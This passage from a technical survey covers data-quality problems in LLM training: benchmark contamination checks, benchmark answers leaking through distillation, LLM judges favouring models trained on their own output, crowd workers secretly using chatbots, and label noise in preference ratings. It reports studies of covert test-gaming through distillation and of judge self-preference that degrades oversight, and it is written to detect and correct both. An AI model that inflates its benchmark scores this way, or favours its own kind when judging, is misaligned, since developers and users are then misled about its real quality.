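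Yang and colleagues added a second step. Embedding search first retrieves the training examples most similar to each test question, and a strong language model then decides whether any of them rephrases it. The table gives their results on questions about US history. An F1 score of 1 means a check flagged every leaked question and nothing else, and 0 means it flagged none of them.

| Check | Exact copies | English paraphrases | Chinese translations |
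|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding search, English model | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Embedding search, multilingual model | 0.990 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embedding search, then a language model | 1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The language model was clearly the best check, though the test was somewhat easy. Half of the pairs were unrelated questions picked at random, which are easier to reject than two different questions about the same battle. The method also costs more and misses any leaked question that the search fails to retrieve.

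Recent projects mostly combine these older checks. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes exact and 8-gram matching, followed by an embedding search for pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. *Optimsyn* (2026), which proposes a way to tune the rubrics that guide data generation, applies similar checks to the validation examples used in tuning. This is sensible because those examples could steer the generator towards the test even if the training data contain no test questions. The highest contamination score in *Optimsyn* on medical and health benchmarks was 0.009.

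A low count of overlaps with test questions can result from a faulty check as well as from clean data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the first version of its n-gram tool missed overlap with SQuAD v2, a reading test, because of a preprocessing fault. That version also mishandled DROP, whose short questions refer to long passages. For multiple-choice tests, the developers had to match the full text of the answers, because the labels A to D occur everywhere.

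Open-ended tasks make it unclear what should count as a leak. Two prompts can both ask for a short story about a lighthouse without being the same test question. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) therefore describes a filter that removes exact matches, but removes other similar prompts only if they also share something specific with the test prompt, such as a quoted title or a named person. The filter removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues for a much wider definition, in which a model may be contaminated if it has met related information that points to the answer. That definition covers paraphrases, but taken literally it would also cover a physics textbook that explains why water boils at a lower temperature on mountains, even though a student model that learns from the textbook has learned what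 the test is supposed to measure.

Overlap between training data and test questions does not always raise a score. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on pretraining data, found that its model did noticeably better on the full HellaSwag test of everyday reasoning than on the questions without overlap. But removing the overlapping examples from the training data did not lower performance. The overlapping questions may have been easier, so comparing leaked and clean questions can exaggerate the effect of a leak.

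A developer who buys a finished model or uses a commercial teacher usually can't search its training data. There are methods for detecting contamination from a model's behaviour, but a review of 55 studies cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concluded that none was reliable across all types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training.

### Benchmark knowledge without benchmark questions

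Searching the training data also fails to detect leakage if the data contain no test questions in any form. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on the answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The teacher was a two-layer version of BERT, a small language model from 2018. A student of the same design then learned from 20,000 medical exam questions by matching the teacher's scores for each option. The student's training data included no GPQA questions, but it got 73.9% of them right, up from 25.8%, which is about chance. OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3%. A two-layer BERT is very unlikely to come that close to o1 through scientific knowledge, so almost all of the gain must have come from the leaked answers.

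The leak depended little on the medical content of the questions. After similar training on school reading exercises, the student scored 69.2%. When the researchers replaced the medical answer options with random characters, it scored 56.6%, and when every option was the same string of the letter a, it still scored 50.0%. The leaked knowledge also persisted through five generations of distillation, in which each student taught the next, and the last student scored 72.2%.

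This looks much like subliminal learning, since in both cases a teacher passed on more to a student of the same design. The two-layer student reached only 59.4% with a 12-layer teacher.

The experiment exaggerates the risk from an ordinary teacher, whose training data contains a benchmark once or a few times among trillions of other tokens. Here the researchers trained the teacher only on the test, and they gave the student the teacher's full scores for every option, not only its text. The effect was also much smaller with more recent models, such as a Llama 3.2 student with 3 billion parameters, which reached 39.4%. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) extends the work to sampled text as well as token probabilities, using number lists and general instructions as training data. It reports that benchmark knowledge can pass through data unrelated to the test, including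 number lists. Decontaminating the student's data can't prevent this, so the developer would need to know what the teacher trained on, or test the student on questions that weren't in the teacher's training data.

### Judges that favour their own students

Multiple-choice tests can be graded with an answer key, but for essays, advice and other open-ended answers, developers often show an LLM judge answers from two models and ask which is better. The judge may also have written the training data for one of those models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use that term for cases in which a judge overrates a student model because the judge, or a related model, wrote the student's training data.

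The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from the pretrained versions because earlier post-training might have included another model's text. The judges then compared pairs of students on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

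In one comparison on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's 55.1% of the time. Gemini, reading the same answers, preferred GPT-4o's student only 36.8% of the time. If W(i, j) is the win rate that teacher j, acting as judge, gives to the student of teacher i, the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W(j,j)-A_j}{A_j}\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}{2}$$

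with A_j defined in the same way. GPT-4o's student had an average win rate of 45.95%, so its own teacher rated it 19.9% above that average. Gemini rated its own student at 63.2%, which is 16.9% above that student's average of 54.05%. The mean of the two figures is 18.4%.

A real difference in quality can't easily produce this result, because it should move both judges' ratings in the same direction. But the score does not show which judge is less accurate. To find out, the researchers had three people compare answers to 100 questions. Gemini was the most biased towards its own students and Llama the least, measured against the three people's majority votes.

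Averaged over both tests, the score for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% with Mistral students and 21.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. That could mean neither judge favours its own students, but two judges that prefer the same style would also score near zero, even if both overrated it.

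The researchers then varied the relation between teacher and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Average leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Teacher had trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3 |
| Teacher had trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9 |
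| Same family, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8 |

The cases in the second and third rows are the hardest to deal with in practice, because a developer can avoid using one model as both teacher and judge but may not know whose outputs the teacher was trained on. Mixing in answers from humans or other models reduced the bias roughly in proportion to the amount added, with no safe threshold.

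The score also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% when the student was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the related model's own text, but 5.2% when the related model only chose between two answers and the student learned from those choices by direct preference optimisation (DPO). This result and an experiment in which another model rewrote the answers before judging both fit the earlier finding that students readily copy a teacher's style. In that experiment, removing stylistic features lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, each change removed only about a quarter of the effect, so style and format are unlikely to be the whole cause.

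### A judge's liking for its own text

Preference leakage resembles self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers that it wrote itself. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, cite evidence that self-preference is stronger when a judge can recognise its own text and when the text has low perplexity for it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

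$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 is equivalent to giving each token a probability of one half. Llama 3.1 8B had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from other small models and 7.04 on human answers.

Preference leakage doesn't seem to happen because judges recognize their own students' answers. When Li, Sun and colleagues asked judges whether their own students had written an answer, the judges were right between 41% and 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher. A better explanation may be that judges prefer text that has low perplexity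 for them, which a student that copies a judge's phrasing probably writes, but the experiments didn't test this.

Schaffelder and Gatt found that fine-tuning a judge reduced its self-preference, most with human data and least with data from a single model. Fine-tuning a judge on one model's answers may therefore leave more of this bias than using several sources.

Preference leakage is harder to spot than self-preference on public leaderboards, because leaderboards show the judge and the tested models but seldom the models' training data. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard both use GPT-4 as the judge and include models that were trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, where people vote on the answers, and the GPT-4 version used as the judge ranked one place higher. These differences are too small, and involve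 too few models, to establish that either bias distorted the rankings, so the controlled experiments are much better evidence.

### Finding out whether a gain is real

Suppose a student's score on an open-ended test improves after training on generated data. Changing either the questions or the judge gives different results for each explanation:

| Cause of the gain | New private questions, same judge | Old questions, unrelated judge | Old questions, human experts |
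|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test questions | Shrinks | Remains | Remains |
| Preference leakage | Remains | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Better answers in general | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Self-preference would produce the same pattern as preference leakage, but only if the judge wrote the answers itself. Several causes can also act at once, in which case a gain will shrink without disappearing.

New questions may be harder than the old ones, so the test needs a comparison model that wasn't exposed to the leak. Suppose the student from the earlier example scores 65.25% on the old questions and 57% on the new ones, while the comparison model scores 58% and 55%. The student's score fell by 8.25 points and the comparison model's by 3, so about 5.25 points of the student's score on the old questions were probably due to the leak. Small tests can't measure this well, because even with 400 questions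 in each set, the standard error of one model's change is about 3.5 points.

Yang and colleagues recommended exams that are used only once, such as the problems in a weekly coding contest. Mansurov and colleagues suggested private benchmarks that keep the correct answers hidden. Outsiders found mistakes in MMLU, but they can't check a private test for them. A test also stops being private if anyone sends its questions to a company that might train on them, and using a commercial LLM judge to mark the answers requires sending it the questions.

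An unrelated judge should come from a different developer and have had no part in the training data, but it may still share the teacher's preferences, as the near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama suggest. Using several judges is safer than using one. Human experts are the best check on facts, although people also have biases, including a preference for long answers, which many LLM judges share.

Correcting a biased judge is possible but unreliable. Li, Sun and colleagues measured GPT-4's bias on answers that people had already compared, subtracting how often it wrongly preferred the other model from how often it wrongly preferred its student. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 when they told GPT-4 to be impartial, and 18.7 when they paraphrased the text. The best method estimated the bias from similar held-out cases and adjusted each judgement for it, which reduced the difference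 to 7.3.

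## Annotators who use AI to do the work

A developer who buys human answers from a data firm or crowd platform rarely sees how the workers produced them. If a contractor pastes the Everest question into a chatbot and submits its answer of 80 °C, the buyer will mistake a model's error for an expert's judgement. Workers can also ask a chatbot which of two answers is better, or have it draft a rubric.

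### Why workers turn to chatbots

Annotators paid by the task earn more per hour if they work faster. At $1 a task, a worker who takes four minutes earns $15 an hour, while one who gets the text from a chatbot in one minute earns $60. The temptation to use a chatbot is greater when the ordinary rate is low. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in Germany who earned $7 an hour, below the legal minimum, and British job advertisements from the platform Outlier that offered less than the minimum wage and warned of even lower rates for onboarding and overtime.

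The timing of payment also affects the incentive to use AI. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, American crowd platforms generally pay when a worker submits a task, while Chinese ones often pay only after the work has passed an assessment. Workers who are paid on submission can earn more by hurrying. Assessing the work first should discourage bad work, but a careful worker can then spend hours on a task and earn nothing. Using a chatbot reduces the time a worker risks spending without pay.

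Insecure contracts add to the pressure. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, whose account Longreads (2026) excerpted, was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that the workforce also tripled on the project that cut the time for each task and withheld pay for overruns, so workers had to compete for tasks as well as finish them faster.

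Low pay can't fully explain why annotators use AI to do the work. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily read and rate real ChatGPT conversations (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). Some assignments reportedly pay more than $50 an hour (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*), yet contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their places for using AI.

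The type of task probably matters at least as much. A chatbot can do the whole job if the worker's instructions also work as a prompt, as they do for summaries and many example answers. Multiple-choice ratings are just as easy to hand over, and because the worker submits only a letter, nobody can recognise a machine's writing style in the answer.

### The first measurements

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first well-known estimate of how many crowd workers use AI to do their tasks, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowd-work platform, $1 to summarise an abstract from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in about 100 words. The task came from an older study of how information gets lost as people retell it, which can't be measured if a machine does the retelling. After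 removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries by 44 workers.

General-purpose detectors performed badly on such short technical texts. The commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier on the original abstracts, 128 human summaries from the older study, and 320 summaries ChatGPT had written from the workers' instructions. The classifier was 99% accurate on held-out summaries and 97% accurate on summaries of abstracts absent from its training data.

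The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) at least an even chance of being machine-written. At a threshold of 98%, the count fell to 15 (33%). The often-repeated estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used AI comes from these two figures. That range reflects only the choice of threshold. Including sampling error, which is large with so few summaries, widens it to between 20% and 61%.

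The researchers also recorded keystrokes and pasting. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, though often only phrases from the abstract. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared less than a tenth of their text with the original, the classifier, which had no access to the keystrokes, marked 10 as synthetic. It marked none of the five fully typed summaries. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human texts would still flag none of the five about one time in six. A worker could also have retyped a chatbot's answer.

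Veselovsky and colleagues deliberately chose a task that was tedious for people and easy for a model, and they described the study as work in progress. The instructions did not forbid AI. The result shows that undisclosed AI use was already common in June 2023 on one task well suited to it. It can't be generalized to preference ratings or to the professionals whom data firms recruit today.

### Requests and hurdles

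The follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), moved the task to Prolific, a platform popular with researchers. Three ways of counting gave estimates of AI use between 33% and 35% among 168 workers. The team then randomly assigned 720 other workers to nine conditions, each combining one of three kinds of request with one of three kinds of technical hurdle. The table gives the estimated percentage of AI-written summaries in each condition.

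| Request to the worker | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| Indirect (use your own words) | 28.5 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Direct (do not use AI) | 24.0 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

Combining a direct request with either hurdle reduced AI use by a little over 40%. The indirect request had no clear effect. Workers who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use it for the task, which suggests that workers use it partly out of habit and not only by calculation.

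Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI worked poorly. Of the 31 who showed near-certain signs of AI use, such as an impossibly short completion time or leftovers from ChatGPT's web page in the pasted text, only 11 admitted it.

Prevention also had drawbacks. The machine-written summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords and the human ones kept 31%, so the AI users' work was better by this measure. Among summaries that the classifier judged human, a direct request not to use AI lowered the share of keywords kept by about 6 percentage points. Disabling copy and paste removes the researcher's most useful sign of cheating, and a worker who has ignored a ban has more reason to hide it. The hurdles are probably less effective now, since even in 2023 models had begun to read images and some tools could send selected text to a model without copying.

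The machine-written summaries were also much more alike, with a homogeneity score of 46%, compared with 27% for the human-written ones. This matters for training because developers pay many people partly to get varied answers.

### What researchers had noticed by 2026

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, about their experience between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had observed AI use in their data. The 44 reported these signs, among others:

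| Sign | Researchers reporting it (%) |
|---|---|
| A writing style like AI's | 63.6 |
| Unusually fast completion | 63.6 |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 43.2 |
| Close similarity between workers' answers | 31.8 |
| Leftover markup formatting | 31.8 |
| The worker said so | 20.5 |
| A result from an automated detector | 11.4 |

Most of these signs require subjective judgement. Fast work is a more reliable sign of low effort than of AI use, and a fluent answer may come from a person who writes well.

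The 44% is the share of researchers who reported AI use, not the share of answers written by AI. Suppose a researcher collects 500 answers, each with a 1% chance of being AI-written, and has a 20% chance of noticing each AI-written answer. The chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%, so even this little AI text could lead most researchers to report it. Conversely, a researcher whose dataset is full of AI text may report none, because the text is well disguised or because they never looked for it. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported AI use more often (60%), perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. People who saw AI use as a problem were also more likely to answer the survey.

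Of the 44 respondents, 25 excluded suspect answers, 12 kept them with a label, and 6 kept them without treating them differently (some did more than one of these). Since 38 of the 100 experienced respondents had collected data to train models, some unlabelled machine text has probably entered training sets this way. Forty-one of the 44 had expected AI use before they began, but ten of those took no precautions, and five of the ten didn't know which to take.

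### Contractors on commercial projects

Academic crowd work is only a rough guide to the commercial projects that supply the leading developers. Those developers publish almost nothing about how often their contractors use AI, so the best public information comes from journalists. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report, draws on internal documents and accounts from three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said that data firms had dismissed people for using AI. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and supplied what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor said they had wanted "a little boost" and did not enjoy the job.

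The firms employ other contractors as reviewers, partly to catch AI use. The firms forbid detectors such as GPTZero, which they consider unreliable, and don't let reviewers use AI, including translation tools and the writing aid Grammarly. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern of someone's work, from signs such as repeated words, many em dashes and very quick completion. They must not tell the worker what made them suspicious, because that would help the worker hide AI use. This secrecy is reasonable, but it leaves honest workers little to respond to when they are suspected.

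Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

*New Scientist* published similar accounts in June 2026, which HuffPost Greece relayed. A worker identified as Alice said that using AI to do the work was widespread and that only careless people got caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another worker, Bob, had used AI against the rules before he was promoted to a job catching others who did. His firm took screenshots of workers' computers at random times, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab. A third, Carol, began by having a model check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. By the end, models were doing most of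 the writing, with one producing scenarios and another the accompanying files, although no single step in her account looks like fraud.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox about a different fault. This person either ignored the answers and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Deliberately picking the worst answer does more damage. Suppose 80 of 100 honest raters would choose the 70 °C answer over the 80 °C one. If ten of the 100 choose at random instead, the expected number falls to 77. If those ten always choose the wrong answer, it falls to 72. The majority is still right in both cases, and the contractor did wonder whether one rater among hundreds made any difference. But if only one person rates each pair, nobody can outvote a bad rater, and every pair that rater reverses trains the reward model in the wrong direction.

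Anonymous accounts can establish that these things happen. In this case, the documents support what the contractors said about the rules, and Mercor's reply confirms the ban and the removals. But "all the time" is one person's impression and can't give a rate. The number of dismissals wouldn't give one either, because it depends on how hard a firm looks and how many honest people it wrongly accuses. The accounts also don't show how much of the suspect work reached a training set, since firms may discard it, and none of them links it to a fault in a released model. The fourth contractor's claim is even harder to check, because a deliberate bad choice looks the same in the data as an honest mistake.

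### What a detector leaves behind

Arithmetic helps explain why the reviewers may not rely on detectors. Suppose that workers submit 10,000 answers and that AI wrote 3,000 of them. A detector catches 80% of AI text (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of human text (its false alarm rate). It flags 2,400 AI answers and 350 human ones, so 12.7% of the flagged answers are human-written. If a buyer discards every flagged answer, the remaining 7,250 still include the 600 AI answers that the detector missed, or 8.3%.

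| AI share of submissions | Sensitivity | Flagged | Honest share of flagged | AI share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 2,750 | 12.7% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 80% | 875 | 54.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 40% | 1,550 | 22.6% | 21.3% |

In the second row, AI use is rare and more than half of the flagged answers were written without AI, so a firm that dismissed people over a single flag would be wrong more often than right. Workers who follow Alice's advice may halve the detector's sensitivity, as in the third row, where more than a fifth of the supposedly clean data is AI text.

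Detectors are better at estimating a total than at judging individuals. If F is the share of answers flagged, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, the share of AI text is

$$\pi = \frac{F - f}{s - f}$$

For the first row, the correction gives (0.275 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.30, the true share of AI answers, though it doesn't identify which 3,000 answers those are. Veselovsky and colleagues used this kind of correction in their follow-up. It requires knowing s and f for the workers in question. In the third row, a firm that still assumed 80% sensitivity would estimate 14% instead of 30%.

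### Scoring workers against one another

AI-text detectors are built for prose, so they can't tell whether a chatbot produced a rating, which may be just the letter A. Checking whether a worker agrees with others doesn't help either, because chatbots often agree with people. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers matched a human's more closely than two experts' choices matched each other. A plain agreement score would therefore rank someone who copied GPT-4 above an expert.

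Their solution belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score people by how well their answers predict other people's when nobody knows the right answers. The buyer first has a language model label the same questions, then measures how much two workers agree beyond what the model's labels explain. For two-way choices, the score is in essence

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on the same question} \mid Z) - P(\text{agree across different questions} \mid Z)$$

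where Z is the buyer's model label, and both questions in the second term have the same one.

Suppose that, among comparisons in which the model chose answer A, people prefer A in 70% and B in the rest, and that an honest worker reports the human preference 90% of the time. Two honest workers agree on the same question with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each chooses A in 66% of these comparisons, so their answers to two different questions match with probability 0.66² + 0.34² = 0.55. An honest worker's score is the difference between these probabilities, 0.27. A worker who copies the model always answers A, which matches an honest worker's answer 66% of the time whether the questions are the same or different, so the copier scores zero. Two copiers also score zero, because their answers always match on both the same question and different ones.

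The example assumes that the buyer's model gives exactly the same labels as the cheater's. In general, the method's strongest guarantee requires that, once the buyer's labels are taken into account, the cheater's model adds no information about the truth and two cheaters' labels have nothing further in common. Zhang and colleagues tested both conditions and found that neither generally held, even when the buyer and the cheater ran the same model separately.

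A weaker condition did generally hold when the buyer used the same model as the cheater. After accounting for the buyer's labels, two people's answers had more in common than a person's and a model's answers, or two models' answers. This is enough to detect workers who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the others, but not workers who form their own view and then blend it with the model's answer. The method also treats workers as interchangeable and assumes that the buyer wants human judgement.

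The researchers replaced some workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some mostly repeated the most common label. On 10,461 comparisons between model answers, the method scored a randomly chosen original worker above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four older methods. On judgements of toxic comments, it beat the best alternative by only two points. Some original workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had difficult questions or had been cheating themselves.

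These tests are promising for ratings, where little else works, but they were evaluated with simulated cheaters and a buyer who had used the right model. The method also needs several people to answer each question, which multiplies the cost. If human and model judgements matched completely, honest workers would also score zero, because their answers would give the buyer no information beyond the model's.

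### An unrecorded teacher

When a contractor submits a chatbot's answer and the developer uses it for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer is unknowingly distilling that chatbot, and the student can copy its style and errors as it would any teacher's. In ordinary distillation, the developer chooses the teacher, can test it, and can avoid one that shares the student's base model. A dataset from contractors may contain text from many chatbots, but its records list only people as the writers. If a contractor used a competitor's product, the developer is also training on that competitor's output without a licence. If a contractor for OpenAI used ChatGPT, the teacher and student might share a checkpoint. Subliminal learning is strongest under that condition, though nobody has shown that it happens through contractors' work.

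When a contractor lets a chatbot choose between two answers, the developer pays the rate for human work but gets an LLM's preference, and the reward model learns from that preference instead of a person's.

The most serious consequence may be the loss of an independent check. Suppose a teacher model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and human reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 20 get through. Now suppose that for 30% of the answers, the reviewers ask the same model, which approves all of its own mistakes. All 30 errors in that group get through, along with 14 of the other 70, for a total of 44. Every answer is still recorded as reviewed by a human. Agreement between reviewers, a common measure of quality, would probably rise even as the checking got worse, because two people who consult the same chatbot give the same verdict.

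Evaluation has the same weakness. Human experts can expose a student model that scores well only because a related LLM judge gives its style high scores. If the experts quietly consult that judge, their ratings will be inflated too. Model collapse seems a less immediate danger. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told *New Scientist* that it probably doesn't happen in practice, because even 10% human data is enough to prevent it.

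### When a model's help improves the labels

Using a model can make annotation more accurate. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, had 415 Mechanical Turk workers sort 3,177 passages from scientific abstracts into five types, such as background or finding. They followed good practice by giving a qualification test, removing poor workers and collecting 20 labels per passage on each of two interfaces. The best method of combining the workers' labels was 81.5% accurate. GPT-4 alone reached 83.6%, and adding its labels to the workers' raised accuracy to 87.5%.

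That model is now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models, human coders and 165 crowd workers on annotation tasks from 14 published papers. Models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the coders consistently less often. The researchers had disabled copy and paste and checked for bots, so undisclosed AI use is unlikely to explain much of the gap. A buyer who wants accurate labels for tasks like these might reasonably prefer a model to unassisted crowd workers.

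But the gain that He and colleagues measured came from combining the workers, who were better at recognising findings, with GPT-4, which was better at every other category. If the workers had secretly copied GPT-4, the combined labels would have been no more accurate than GPT-4's own 83.6%, and would have cost much more. Accuracy is also the wrong standard for preference data that are meant to record what people like.

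Most of the researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed make a similar distinction. Of the 120 who gave a view on when AI help is acceptable, 14 said never, while 61 would accept some uses, such as correcting grammar or answering factual questions. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend telling workers which uses are allowed and having them report the tool, the kind of help and how far they relied on it. A developer could then train on model-assisted answers but keep them out of tests meant to measure human judgement.

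## Label errors and disagreement in human ratings

Suppose 100 annotators compare two correct answers to the Everest question. One answer is a single sentence, and the other is longer and explains the role of air pressure. If 74 annotators choose the longer answer, some of the other 26 may have misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, while others may have preferred the short one. The mistakes are label noise, meaning errors with no consistent direction, and the preferences for the short answer are honest disagreement. The dataset records both the same way, so a reward model can't distinguish them.

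### How often raters agree

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that in one of the first experiments on training language models with human preferences, researchers chose the same answer out of four about 60% of the time. They agreed with their paid annotators only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. A later team gave annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback, and reached 77% agreement on pairs of answers. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of pairs, and a second group, hired without a screening test, agreed on 77.3%.

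*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic had chosen workers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by label agreement. It hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

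Raters still disagree when they are experts and take their time. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of professional work, experts from each occupation averaged over an hour per comparison and agreed 71% of the time. Asking narrower questions does more to raise agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of overall preferences, but on 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone. In *MKA* (2026), another test of professional tasks, human raters gave the same verdict on individual pass-or-fail criteria 99.8% of the time.

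These percentages are not directly comparable, because raters also agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

With two equally common choices, chance agreement is 50%, so agreement of 72.6% becomes a kappa of 0.45 and 63% becomes 0.26. The correction matters more when one verdict is common. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's medical answer met a given criterion. The physicians, usually two per case, were unanimous in 77.5% of cases. But they marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.36.

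### Why agreement is not accuracy

If two annotators each choose the right answer with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 72.6% then implies that each annotator is right about 84% of the time. But the calculation assumes that every question has one right answer and that nothing misleads both annotators at once. If the confident tone of the 80 °C answer fools everyone, they all agree on the wrong label.

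Developers can also raise agreement by selecting which ratings to keep. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced an open preference dataset, collected up to five ratings per answer, kept the three that agreed most, and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Some of that gain probably reflects better data, but selection alone would have produced part of it. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always match, so keeping the three that agree most gives perfect agreement even though the ratings are random. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, which HelpSteer2 used. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which used specialists for code, science and foreign languages, reports a kappa of 0.890. Comparing such figures requires knowing how many ratings each developer discarded.

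### What random flips do to the scores

Let p be the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B, and let e be the probability that an annotator records the opposite of what they meant. The share of labels that favour A is then

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, if a fraction p of people prefer response A to response B, the score gap between them should be log(p/(1 − p)). If 90% of people prefer A, the gap should be 2.20. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, only 74% favour A, and the fitted gap is 1.05.

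| Flip rate | Labels favouring A (%) | Fitted score gap | Labels needed to detect a weak preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 82 | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74 | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 66 | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58 | 0.32 | 25× |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | No number is enough |

The order of the two answers survives at any flip rate below 50%, because

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

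The same factor, 1 − 2e, shrinks the signal a developer has to detect, so the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², as the last column shows.

Flipped labels shrink the reward gap more for strong preferences than for mild ones. If 99% of people prefer A, perhaps because B contains a dangerous mistake, the true gap is 4.60. A flip rate of 20% reduces it to 1.35, not far above the 1.05 for a pair with 90% support. No pair can have a gap above 1.39 at that flip rate, so the reward model largely loses the distinction between minor and serious flaws.

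As a result, tuning changes the model less. With the drift penalty used for InstructGPT, reinforcement learning ideally multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. For β = 1, the factor is 9 with clean labels and 2.8 with the noisy ones. A developer can compensate by lowering β, but this doesn't restore the lost distinction between strong and mild preferences.

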